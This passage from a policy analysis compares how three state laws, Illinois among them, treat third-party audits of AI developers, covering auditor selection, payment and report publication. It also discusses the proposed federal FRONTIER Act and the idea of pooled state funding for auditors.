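| May it choose its own auditor? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the register for audits that the law covers |
| May it pay the auditor? | Yes, if payment doesn't depend on the result | Yes, at market rates and on the same condition | Yes, reasonable compensation |
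| May it use several? | Nothing forbids it | Nothing forbids it | Nothing forbids it |
| Must it publish the report? | Yes, with redactions | No | No |

None of the three laws specifies how several auditors should divide their work or what happens if they disagree. The obvious reading of the Illinois act is that one auditor covers the whole safety section and one person signs. If a developer hired two auditors and each examined half, it's unclear whether either report would satisfy the act. If each examined everything, the developer might have to publish both reports, but the act refers throughout to a single "third party" and its report. Illinois could settle this by requiring developers to publish every audit of the same subject.

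Further laws are likely. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which would create independent verification organisations at the federal level. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped to draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". The Illinois act allows a developer to comply with a federal law instead if that law's requirements, including those for audits, are at least substantially equivalent. One national standard could therefore replace several state ones, but any weakness in it would then apply nationwide.

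Illinois already has part of what it would need for pooled funding, because the Illinois General Assembly's act makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. The legislature could extend that charge to cover the auditors' fees, and have the state agency assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work.
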